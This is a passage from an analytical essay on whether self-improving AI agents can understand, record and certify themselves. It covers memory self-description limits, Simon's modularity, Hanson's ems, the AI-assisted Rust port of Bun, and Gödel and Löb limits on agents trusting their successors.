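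The same design allows for change. If the tape also describes an extra component, the offspring will have it, and any alteration to its description will pass to later generations. Damage to the description of the constructor, copier or controller is more likely to leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues quote von Neumann's view that machines below a certain size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones.

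### The present contents of memory

Von Neumann's tape describes a machine at rest. In his mathematical version, the parent builds its offspring in passive form, then switches it on. A running machine would find it harder to describe the contents of its own memory.

An agent whose entire memory is 8 bits can be in 2^8, or 256, different states. If it uses 4 bits to record its state and does its work in the other 4, the record can take only 16 values, too few to tell 256 states apart. A 7-bit record has 128 values, which is still too few, and leaves only one bit for work. An 8-bit record is complete, but only because every state is trivially a record of itself, and it leaves the agent no room to store any other fact, such as whether it is raining.

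The record can be complete if the memory never enters most of its possible states. Suppose the agent's circuits always keep the 4-bit record identical to the 4-bit working area. When the record is 1011, the working area must also be 1011, so the whole memory contains 10111011. The record then determines all 8 bits, including its own, but the memory can enter only 16 of the 256 states that 8 bits allow.

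A record of k bits can be complete only if the memory that contains it has at most 2^k possible states. The contents of the memory must therefore be compressible, meaning that one could work them out from something shorter. To keep a complete record of its present state, an agent must use some of its memory for redundant information.

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that no observer can use physical measurement to distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system changes. The theorem does not rule out distinguishing many of those states, and it does not cover past states.

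Svozil gives a different reason for limits on self-measurement, which is that measuring something may disturb it. He assumes that the disturbance always changes the result. Suppose a table has one row for each measurement that a system can make on itself, and as many columns as rows. Changing every result on the diagonal gives a new row that differs from each existing row in at least one place, so the system cannot make the measurement it describes.

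The assumption that a disturbance always changes the result is doubtful in classical physics because, as Svozil recognises, the disturbance can in principle be made as small as one likes, for example by using a very light pendulum to measure a very heavy one. In quantum physics, the measuring device and the object must exchange at least one quantum, which limits how precise a self-measurement can be. But this limits knowledge of one's exact physical state, and a program on an ordinary computer needs to read only its bits. Reading a bit from main memory usually drains the charge that stores it, but the circuit then writes the same bit back. An agent running on a quantum computer would have more difficulty, since no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

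### Pausing, outside records and copies

An agent can avoid most of this problem by examining the state it was in a moment ago. It can pause while the computer copies its entire memory to a disk, then resume and study the copy piece by piece. Laptops save their memory in much the same way when they hibernate.

Yampolskiy objects that the disk then becomes part of the system. If the agent tries to describe itself and the disk together, as they are now, it does face the same problem again. But if it wants to know what its memory contained at noon, a large enough disk can hold the whole answer. The disk adds almost nothing new to describe, because its contents are a copy of the memory at noon.

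Two copies of an agent could also examine each other, with one pausing while the other reads its memory. This applies the shared inspection suggested in the NASA chapter to whole agents. Because the copies have the same program, whatever the examiner learns about the other's program is also true of its own. But their memories will differ once they have had different experiences, so the examiner still lacks a record of its own present state.

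In *Ask LW*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone proposes adding a larger brain that perceives everything in the original one, then a still larger one that perceives everything in that, and so on. However many brains are added, none perceives the last one. A commenter replies that one added brain would be enough if it were a quine, and asks what difference there is between understanding something and being able to specify it fully. They differ considerably, because the 41-character program above specifies itself fully but does not understand anything.

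Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Impossibility Results in AI* that perfect self-awareness is impossible, though they only sketch a proof. They define awareness of something as observing it and having a predictive model of it. An agent aware of everything in itself would therefore have to observe and predict its own observing as it happened. This is much more than knowing its program or studying a saved copy of its memory, so pausing and copying would not give it perfect self-awareness.

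### What self-redesign requires

The permanent part of the limit is that a record of k bits can distinguish at most 2^k states, whoever keeps it. A machine with a larger memory could store an agent's entire present state and have room to spare, but it could not do the same for itself. Adding memory moves the limit on an agent's knowledge of itself but never removes it, because each new bit is one more bit to record.

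To redesign itself, an agent usually needs its program but not a record of its present state. It can copy the program and edit the copy while the old version keeps running. If the new version needs the old one's memories, the agent can pause and hand over a saved copy. Von Neumann's machine could pass on an altered design without any record of what it was doing at the time.

The limit matters more for an agent that stores its memories in the same place as its program. A brain learns by changing the connections that also do its thinking, and nobody can stop a brain to copy them. A neural network that kept adjusting its weights while it worked would have a similar problem, because some weights would change before it had finished reading the rest. But a network can pause, and if its weights filled 2 terabytes and the disk could write 5 gigabytes a second, a complete copy would take less than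 seven minutes.

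## Whether complexity grows faster than the ability to understand it

An agent can save a complete copy of its weights in minutes and still be unable to explain what they do. A more capable agent would bring more intelligence to the task, but it would probably also be more complicated. If its complexity grows faster than its ability to understand complicated things, it will understand less of itself as it improves.

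### A receding target or a fixed threshold

Yampolskiy suspects that complexity could grow faster than the ability to understand it. His Munchausen obstacle depends on the premise that a more complex system may need "exponentially more intelligence" to understand itself. He doesn't prove this premise, and his squirrel example shows only that one kind of animal can't understand itself.

An example with invented numbers shows why exponential growth matters. Suppose an agent has 10 units of intelligence for each unit of complexity, and the intelligence it needs to understand itself is 2 units at complexity 1 and doubles with each added unit of complexity. At complexity 5 it has 50 units of intelligence and needs 32. At complexity 6 it has 60 and needs 64, and the shortfall keeps growing after that. If the requirement rose by 8 units each time instead of doubling, the agent would always have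 enough.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was more hopeful. He suggested that our brains might simply be too weak to understand themselves, whereas some people had wondered whether Gödel's theorem prevents it. A giraffe's brain is much like ours but is far below the level that self-understanding requires. Hofstadter supposed that giraffes, people and much cleverer beings all think by the same basic principles. A mind that could see how those principles produce thought would understand itself, and people may be just below that threshold or even above it.

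If Hofstadter is right, a smarter mind could overcome the limit on self-explanation, because it would have no more principles to learn about itself than a giraffe would. Animals can't show whether the intelligence needed for self-understanding is fixed or rises with a mind's complexity, since a squirrel would fail to understand itself either way. Yampolskiy himself writes that nobody knows how far above human ability an AI must be to begin overcoming the "complexity barrier" to self-understanding, which sounds more like a fixed threshold than a rising one.

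The two writers also require different amounts of understanding. Yampolskiy is concerned with complete self-analysis, whereas Hofstadter wants to know how the principles fit together. An agent could meet Hofstadter's standard without knowing what most of its circuits do.

A proof by Matt Mahoney, reported by Yampolskiy, suggests that in one sense a self-improving program hardly becomes more complex. Mahoney measures a program's complexity by the length of its shortest description. Suppose a program writes its successor without any outside information, the successor writes the next version, and so on. One can then describe the billionth version as the first program followed by a billion steps. Later versions need a longer description only because the number of steps has more digits, and a billion has ten.

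But a short description may not help anyone understand what it produces. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find that move just by reading the rules. Mahoney's result also assumes that the program learns nothing from the world. If a system learns from data, its shortest description can grow with everything it learns.

### How structure changes the difficulty

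Whether a system becomes exponentially harder to understand as it grows depends largely on how its parts are connected. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can test only whole combinations would try, on average, half of the 100^10 possibilities, or 50 billion billion. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time in about 500 tries. An eleventh dial would multiply the work by 100 without the clicks, but add only about 50 tries with them.

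Yampolskiy's premise fits an agent that can't understand any of its parts until it understands all of them. It fits less well if the agent can study its parts separately.

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem interact strongly with each other but only weakly with the parts of other subsystems. His example is a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room reach nearly the same temperature in a few hours, while the rooms take days to even out. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it is affected only by the average temperatures of the other rooms, so one thermometer per room is enough.

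Counting pairs of parts gives a rough idea of how much work it saves to divide a system into modules. If 1,000 parts all interact, there are 499,500 pairs to consider. If the parts come in 100 modules of 10, each module contains 45 pairs, or 4,500 across all the modules. Treating each module as a unit adds 4,950 pairs of modules, for a total of 9,450. Grouping the modules into tens and treating each group as a unit reduces the number further.

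| Number of parts | Pairs if all parts interact | Pairs with modules of 10 | Pairs with groups of 10 at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9,450 | 4,995 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 544,500 | 49,995 |

With ten times as many parts, the number of interacting pairs grows about 100-fold if every part interacts with every other, but only about tenfold if the parts are organized in groups of 10 at every level. These figures are an illustration and do not measure how hard a mind is to understand. Three parts together may do something that no two of them do, and a module can be treated as a unit only if its outside connections are weak. Simon mentions an exception in economics, where each industry deals mainly with a few others but consumers buy from nearly all of them. A mind might have a similar hub, such as a memory that every other part uses.

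Simon expected evolved systems to be nearly decomposable because complex organisms can evolve much faster if their components are already stable. He imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so he loses only a little work when he is interrupted. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Simon estimates that Tempus will take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

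Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network that is whole from the start. If training stops early, the network still runs, though less well than with more training. Simon's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a trained network's circuits to form neat modules, though they might for some other reason.

Simon also acknowledged that the world may look hierarchic partly because anything that is not hierarchic escapes our understanding. An agent studying itself could be misled in the same way and conclude that it was made of modules because modules were all it could recognise.

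### Hanson's tangled minds

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, doubts that minds can be divided so neatly into parts. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. An em could copy the file containing its own program, but Hanson expects the program to be very hard to take apart and improve.

In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, Hanson (2016) compares the brain to spaghetti code, software whose parts are badly entangled. Suppose you have dozens of old financial programs that do similar jobs, but only their object code, the machine instructions a compiler produces, and not the source code a programmer could read. Hanson thinks it would be very hard to work out from these programs how to write a generic financial system, and that extracting a generic mind from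 human brains would be the same kind of task.

Smigrodzki replies that brains are not like old software. Programs come in many languages and designs, while ems would be minor variations on a single design that whole sciences already study. Programmers wrote the financial programs in detail, whereas a brain organises itself by applying basic principles to its experience. Those principles are far smaller than the structures they produce, so an engineer would need to know only a few of them to build a generic mind.

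Smigrodzki also argues that the brain is modular. Brain-machine interfaces with a few hundred electrodes can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and part of the spinal cord. An em, with access to the state of every cell, could isolate its most important memories and attitudes and discard the clutter it has accumulated.

Hanson answers that one such result does not show that the brain is more modular than most software. He adds that the few principles might need a lot of other detail to work, and that different parts of the brain might be written in different "languages". He also does not think that learning makes brains special, because old programs for statistical analysis learn from data too and would be just as hard to decipher as the financial programs.

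Smigrodzki's principles play the same role as the ones Hofstadter thought all brains share. Trained networks partly support Smigrodzki, since their builders did not have to decipher an existing mind first. But those builders still understand little of the finished weights, and an em would need comparable knowledge of its own mind to clear out its clutter safely, so Hanson has the better argument on this point. The brain-machine interface does not help Smigrodzki much, because movement signals leave the brain by well-defined routes, while a person's attitudes may not be confined to one place.

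Hanson also thinks that minds become harder to change with age. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he proposes that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He finds this tendency in brains, software, product designs and species. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had already restated the idea as a law covering all software, "including advanced intelligences", and objected that the open-source software behind the internet, such as the Apache web server, had not decayed (Lemire, 2015). A commenter on *Can you think of exceptions?*, also on Overcoming Bias, argued that neural networks do not seem to rot either.

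Hanson still holds the hypothesis. Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, a summary of an interview with him from August 2025, explains that each new feature makes more parts depend on one another. In Simon's terms, years of maintenance turn a nearly decomposable system into one in which almost everything interacts. Programmers can replace an old system piece by piece, but Hanson thinks this only delays its end.

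Superintelligence might make it easy to start again with a new design. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, one participant accepts that intelligence makes it easier to escape an old design, but expects entrenchment to continue "even with superintelligence". Another replies that the economy will do more work in the next hundred years than in all of history so far, so people would have the resources to redo the old design work. This reply is persuasive about designing new systems, but an agent that wants to keep some features of its present mind must still find out which parts produce them.

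In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson reasons about what future software will inherit from us by comparing human minds to the Microsoft systems of 1990. An engineer who worked on those systems would have had more influence on the software of 2016 if Microsoft had stayed dominant for longer.

Similarly, if ems arrive before ordinary software can do most jobs, they will take over those jobs and spend their time studying and modifying emulated brains. The software they write will inherit more from human minds. If ordinary software can do most jobs first, its engineers will copy only the features of the brain that they understand. By the time they understand more, they may have invested too much in other approaches to switch. AI has so far developed without ems, so by Hanson's account it should inherit less of the human mind's design. The same reasoning applies to later AI, which may inherit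 tangled structures from the networks of 2026, perhaps along with some of their values.

### A port of half a million lines

Events in 2026 cast doubt on the view that old software is too costly to rebuild. Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, was written mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers must arrange for each piece of memory to be released after use. Forgetting to do this, or doing it twice, caused many of Bun's bugs. The language Rust automates much of this work and rejects many such mistakes before a program can run.

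In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes converting all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code to Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, at a cost of about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The new version is in wide use. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust files, many of them recognisably Bun's.

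The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes in another post, concluded that projects are no longer locked into their programming language, since Bun could probably move to any language in a week or two. This is a strong point against Hanson's hypothesis, because switching languages used to be one of the hardest changes to make to a large program.

But Sumner asked for a translation that kept the architecture and looked like a mechanical conversion of the Zig code into Rust, leaving improvements for later. Copies of Claude converted 1,448 files using a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust patterns. Other copies searched the converted code for faults without seeing the reasoning behind it. Before Sumner accepted the new version, it had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks.

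Parts of the job did require some understanding of the design. The Zig code often did not state how long a piece of memory would remain in use, so Claude had to trace how the program used it. Sumner also wanted to divide the code into about 100 separately compiled packages, which could not have circular dependencies, so Claude had to decide where the code that caused them belonged. A translator working line by line could not have answered these questions, though each answer concerned only a small part of the program.

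The mistakes show where this understanding failed. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but failed in the Rust one. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that checked for an error also added a file to a list that Bun needed. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust removes checks of that type from the version users get, so the file never reached the list. Someone who knew what the line was for would have kept that step separate from the check.

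Another regression fits Yampolskiy's worry that harmless errors could pass unnoticed from one generation of a self-improving system to the next until they combined to cause a failure. The Zig code contained a small counting error in the part of Bun that stores file names. Claude copied the error into Rust and left in place a temporary value that cut the number of names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, and the change also made it possible to trigger the old error.

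In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig creator Andrew Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch the faults in a million new lines of code when they had missed so many in the old code. Kelley did not admire Bun's code, but he admits that he had not thought the technology could manage such a port. His objection is a good one, because all 19 regressions got past the tests, and the Rust version fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig release. Passing the tests showed only that the two versions behaved the same way in the cases the tests covered.

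The port is therefore good evidence that AI can translate a large program, and some evidence that it can analyse one. It does not show that AI can explain a whole design well enough to replace it with a better one. Bun was also easier to work with than Hanson's financial programs or a table of weights, because Claude had the source code, including the names and comments programmers had written in it. According to Sumner, anyone who understands the old Zig code will understand the new Rust code, so the port preserved people's understanding of Bun and did not have to add to it.

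Easy translation between programming languages may even help old designs last. Bun began as a line-by-line Zig port of part of esbuild, a tool written in Go, so some of esbuild's design has now survived two changes of language. An AI could perhaps move itself to new hardware in the same way and keep parts it did not understand.

### The price of being legible

An agent could avoid some of these problems by adopting a design it can read. Whether it would do so under competition depends on how much performance it would lose.

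Trained networks are still hard to make understandable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes networks whose training forces most of the weights to zero. The circuits that perform simple tasks are about 16 times smaller in these networks than in ordinary ones of similar ability, so they are easier to trace. In a network of a given size, more zeros make the circuits easier to understand but the network less capable. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. But the method takes far more computing power than ordinary training, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that such networks are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while the leading systems have many billions.

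Efficiency can make a system harder to understand. Yampolskiy expects self-improving systems to shrink their code to run faster, perhaps until they reach the smallest program with their level of ability. Simon points out that anything without redundancy is its own simplest description. Together, these claims imply that the smallest program could have no exact explanation shorter than itself, however intelligent it was. It might still have a useful approximate explanation, like the one-sentence model of the chess program.

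But modules also make a system easier to adapt. One participant in the discussion on Overcoming Bias suggests that general systems work well in many environments partly because they are more modular, while specialised systems fit a narrower range. If so, an agent in a stable environment would have less reason to accept the drawbacks of modules than one that expected to change often.

Suppose a legible agent starts with 80 units of ability and a tangled rival with 100. The legible agent improves by 5 per cent each round because it knows which parts to change, while its rival improves by 3 per cent. The legible agent would take the lead in the twelfth round. It needs enough slack to survive until then, like Alexander's animals with a third of an eye, because the tangled agent would win if competition eliminated whichever was behind after five rounds.

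## What an agent can prove about itself and its successors

An agent with a fully understandable design could still want proof that neither its own reasoning nor a successor's would ever lead to false conclusions. Two theorems of logic, by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, limit how much of this self-certification any agent can achieve.

### Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem

Both theorems are about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check each step of a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

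Gödel gave every statement and every proof its own number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers that Peano arithmetic can express. He then constructed a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in Peano arithmetic". If Peano arithmetic proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

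No consistent system that includes Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This is the second incompleteness theorem, and it follows because the system can carry out the preceding argument about itself. It can prove "if this system is consistent, then G has no proof", which is the same as "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, and so it would be inconsistent.

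Löb's theorem is about a more modest kind of self-trust. Mathematicians who trust Peano arithmetic accept, for any statement, that if the system proves it, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this about a statement only if it can prove the statement itself. Let f be any statement for which the system can prove "if f has a proof, then f is true". Let L be a statement that amounts to "if L has a proof, then f is true".

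1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check it, so it can prove that L has a proof. It can also prove L itself, which says that f is true if L has a proof. From these two results it can prove f.
2. The system already accepts that if f has a proof, f is true. So if L has a proof, f is true.
3. That is exactly what L claims. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it has now proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, f is true, and the system has proved that too.

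Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which f is an obvious falsehood such as 0 = 1. The statement "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1 is true" is equivalent to saying that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved its own consistency would also prove that 0 = 1.

### Machines that know their own code

Logicians have worked out what these theorems imply for an idealised machine that knows things about itself. The machine knows arithmetic and every logical consequence of what it knows. Everything it knows is true, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Some program lists everything the machine knows, and the machine knows its own code if it knows which program does this. It knows that it is truthful if, for every statement, it knows "if I know this, it is true".

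William Reinhardt proved in 1985 that no such machine can know both its own code and that it is truthful. To see roughly why, suppose a machine knows that it is program 5,000 and that it is truthful. Let G be the statement "program 5,000 never lists G".

1. The machine knows that program 5,000 lists exactly what it knows. So it knows that G is true if, and only if, it does not know G.
2. It knows that it is truthful. So it knows that if it knew G, G would be true, in which case it would not know G.
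3. It concludes that it does not know G.
4. But this is what G claims, so the machine now knows G. Program 5,000 therefore lists G, which makes G false, and the machine knows something false.

A machine that lacks either piece of self-knowledge avoids the contradiction. If it knows only that it is some program, it has no number to put into G. Reinhardt conjectured that no other statement would lead to a contradiction either, and Timothy Carlson proved him right in 2000, using deep theorems about infinite ordinal numbers. Such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it is a machine, but it cannot also know which machine it is.

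Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, gives up the other piece, a result that first appeared in Alexander's 2013 dissertation. The machine knows exactly which program it is and is truthful, but does not know that it is truthful, so step 2 fails. The construction starts with a list of axioms for each number n. Each list includes arithmetic and the claim "I am program n", but leaves out the claim that the machine is truthful. A computer can turn each list into a program that prints everything that follows from it. For most values of n, that program and program n print different things, so the claim "I am program n" is false. But Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees at least one n for which the two programs print the same things. For that n, the claim and the other axioms are true, so everything the machine deduces from them is true.

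A machine can have a complete description of itself and reason soundly, yet be unable to prove that its reasoning is sound. More intelligence would not help if the machine can already derive every consequence of its axioms.

### A ladder of machines

Alexander describes a series of machines, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each knows the exact code of every machine in the series, including its own, and knows that all the machines with lower numbers are truthful. No machine in the series can know that it is truthful itself, but every machine with a higher number knows this about it. For example, machine 5 cannot know that it is truthful, but machine 6 can. In the terms used earlier, this is a moving limit.

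Alexander proves this for any computably listed order that is well-founded, meaning that one can step down from any machine only finitely many times. If the order allows an endless descent, no such machines exist, at least if they also know some elementary facts about ordinal numbers. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) strengthens this result, showing that agents can know one another's code and truthfulness only in a hierarchy with no endless descent.

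Two machines cannot get around the limit by confirming each other's truthfulness. Suppose A and B each know the other's code and know that the other is truthful. A can run B's program and watch it list the facts that A is truthful and that A is, say, program 5,000. Because A knows that B is truthful, A then knows both facts about itself, which Reinhardt proved impossible. So the two copies described earlier, which pause in turn to read each other's memory, could learn a great deal from each other but could not certify each other's reasoning.

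These results show that machine 6 can know, without contradiction, that machine 5 is truthful, but not how it would find out. If machine 6 is just given machine 5's truthfulness as an extra axiom, its certificate is only as reliable as that axiom, and someone who doubts machine 5 has little reason to be reassured.

### Charlesworth's theorem on fallible agents

Reinhardt's machine never knows anything false, but people and trained networks make mistakes. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) presents a limit that applies to fallible agents too. It concerns halting problems, which are problems of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. These can be very hard even when the program is short. A program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one, and mathematicians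 took more than 350 years to prove that this program never stops.

Suppose an agent can prove, for every program, whether a certain piece of software would give a wrong answer about whether that program halts, and can also prove what answer the software gives, if any. Charlesworth's theorem shows that the agent can then prove that the software lacks the agent's own ability to solve halting problems.

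The proof uses a program that runs the software to check whether the program itself will stop, then does the opposite of the answer. Any answer the software gives is therefore wrong. If the software never gives an answer, the program waits for ever, and the software has failed to give the right answer, which is that the program never stops. An agent that can prove which answer the software gives, or that it gives none, can give the right answer and prove that the software will not.

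If the software is an accurate simulation of the agent, the two always give the same answers, so the agent cannot do better than the simulation. The agent therefore cannot prove all those facts about the simulation. This holds whether the agent is a person, a computer or a whole research institute, and even if it is wrong about everything else.

Charlesworth needs another assumption to draw a conclusion about self-understanding. The computer scientist Donald Knuth remarked that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. Charlesworth bases "Knuth's Thesis" on this remark. The thesis holds that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires the ability to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. If the thesis is true, no agent can fully understand itself. Charlesworth takes no position on the thesis, and presents the theorem as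 a restriction only on what an agent can deduce about itself.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Charlesworth's conclusion without the condition about Knuth's thesis, and infers that a system which does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. This does not follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out proving, for each of infinitely many programs, whether one's own verdict on it would be wrong, and an explanation requires much less than that. The chess program could correctly model itself as looking six moves ahead and counting pieces without proving anything of the kind.

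### The Löbian obstacle

In Alexander's series, the higher machines know that the lower ones are truthful. A self-improving agent needs to know that its successor is truthful, the successor needs to know the same about the next agent, and so on for as long as improvement continues. Alexander's theorem rules out such a series going on forever.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found the same difficulty in 2013 when they tried to model an AI that modifies itself. As Yudkowsky's announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains, they wanted agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeated like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design fails because of what they call the Löbian obstacle:

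1. An agent has a goal and takes an action only after proving that the action achieves the goal.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same formal system. To build it, the agent must first prove that doing so achieves the goal.
3. By Vinge's principle, the agent cannot work out in advance everything that a more intelligent successor will do. It has to rely on the rule, which guarantees that whenever the successor acts, it has a proof that the action achieves the goal.
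4. The agent must therefore get from "there is a proof that this action achieves the goal" to "this action achieves the goal".
5. By Löb's theorem, the agent's formal system can prove that step only for actions that it can already prove will achieve the goal.
6. So the agent would need its own proof for each action the successor might take. If it could produce all of those, it would hardly need a more intelligent successor.

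The rule would even stop an agent from approving a plan to keep running unchanged. Under that plan, the agent relies on its later self to pursue its goal, and that later self will act on proofs the agent has not yet seen.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system. For example, an agent whose axioms include "whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true" can trust a successor that uses only Peano arithmetic. But the successor lacks that extra axiom, so it cannot approve another agent like itself. If the first agent had ten such axioms, each stating that whatever Peano arithmetic and the earlier axioms prove is true, each successor would have one fewer, and none would be left after ten generations. In general, each agent in the sequence must be able to prove strictly less than the one that built it, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes.

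A successor with a weaker formal system need not be less capable in other ways. It could run a thousand times faster and know far more physics, since very little physics depends on axioms about the reliability of other axioms. But it loses some of its ability to approve successors by proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they thought these only partly resolved the underlying puzzles.

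### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The best-known design for self-improvement by proof is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s. One part of its initial program deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary method for earning rewards. The other part searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would earn a higher expected reward than keeping the old program and continuing to search. When the machine finds such a proof, it switches.

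Schmidhuber proved that every switch to a new program is optimal in a particular sense, because the machine's proof compares switching now with continuing to search and so already accounts for any better program it might have found by waiting. Zhang and colleagues add that a single theorem covers every level, so the machine does not need a separate proof that its way of making improvements is itself an improvement, and then another proof about that.

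But the optimality applies only to improvements the machine can prove. Löb's theorem causes no difficulty if a new program would earn its extra reward by running the same calculations in half the time. But if the extra reward would come from later rewrites that the new program makes based on its own proofs, the machine must show that those proofs can be trusted, and it faces the Löbian obstacle again.

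Hibbard raises a different objection, that proof does not make an agent certain about the world. A proof that a new program will do better depends on assumptions about how likely various future observations are and on the machine's memory being reliable. Hibbard considers these assumptions arbitrary and concludes that a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. This is persuasive, because an agent that proved its successor sound using a faulty memory chip would have less reason for confidence than one that had tested the successor on several machines.

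According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-modifying systems use statistical estimates or test scores instead of this kind of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code around a language model, uses external benchmarks to test whether a change has helped.

### Hibbard's finite agents

Hibbard also argues that agents can avoid the Löbian obstacle, because Gödel's theorems depend on there being infinitely many numbers. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the universe can hold no more than about 10^124 bits of information over the next trillion years. An agent in such a universe has only finitely many possible states, observations and actions, so it could reason about them in a theory that covers only finitely many objects.

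In a theory of this kind, we can settle any question the theory can express by checking cases. Hibbard's example is an arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, in which the count returns to 0 after 2, so that 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 × 2 = 1. To find out whether every number can be added to some number to make 0, we check all three. Since 0 + 0, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 all equal 0, the answer is yes. The theory can also never contradict itself.

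Checking every case works well for small systems. A controller with 20 bits of memory has 1,048,576 possible states, and an agent could examine the controller's behaviour in all of them. But a successor with 420 bits would have more states than the universe has bits by Lloyd's estimate, and a capable successor would have many billions of bits. Hibbard recognises that a real agent would need shortcuts and might fail to find proofs of some true statements, but he regards this as an ordinary shortage of memory and time, unlike the difficulty Gödel found.

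Hibbard is right that the two are different, but under his solution an agent could not prove its own consistency within its theory. A finite theory cannot even express its own consistency, because that is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs. The agent's reasoning would still be consistent, and a logician working outside the theory could see why. Hibbard mentions that the logician Dan Willard has found systems weaker than Peano arithmetic that prove their own consistency. An agent could use one of these if it gave up some ordinary arithmetic.

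A large machine can check a small one by examining every state, but no machine has enough time or memory to do this to itself. For systems too complicated to prove safe, Hibbard recommends that designers estimate the probability of failure and minimize it.

### Trust without proof

An agent that works with probabilities only has to consider it likely enough that its successor is sound, not prove it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

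An agent would then need sensible probabilities for claims about computations it has not finished, including its own. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a method for assigning them, called logical induction. A logical inductor might give a 10 per cent probability to the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is 7, and revise this after working out the digit. Probabilities usually count as rational if no bookmaker could offer the agent a set of bets on which it was certain to lose. That test is too strict here, because a bookmaker who had already calculated the digit could always win. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can win an unlimited amount from the agent.

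A reasoner that meets this standard comes to trust its own future beliefs. If it supposes that it will later be more than 90 per cent sure of a claim, its confidence in the claim under that assumption is already at least about 90 per cent. Löb's theorem prevents a formal system from trusting its own proofs in a similar way. But the reasoner develops this trust only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that its early beliefs can be almost anything.

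Trusting one's future beliefs differs somewhat from trusting one's future decisions. *Understanding Trust* defines one agent as trusting another, possibly its own later self, if it would not choose to modify the other when given the chance. An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent has to know that it will follow the same theory later, but not what it will do.

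The proof relies on strong assumptions. The environment can reward or punish the agent only for what it does, not for how it thinks. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe their results as sketches and expect even improved versions to be unrealistic, so nobody has yet proved that a realistic agent would trust its successors. But although Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding proof, no theorem rules out well-founded trust of this kind.

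### Whether an agent needs to certify itself

The permanent limit is that an agent that reasons consistently and can do ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that its whole system of reasoning is sound, however intelligent it becomes. It can add an axiom stating that its old system is sound, but it then has a new system whose soundness it cannot prove.

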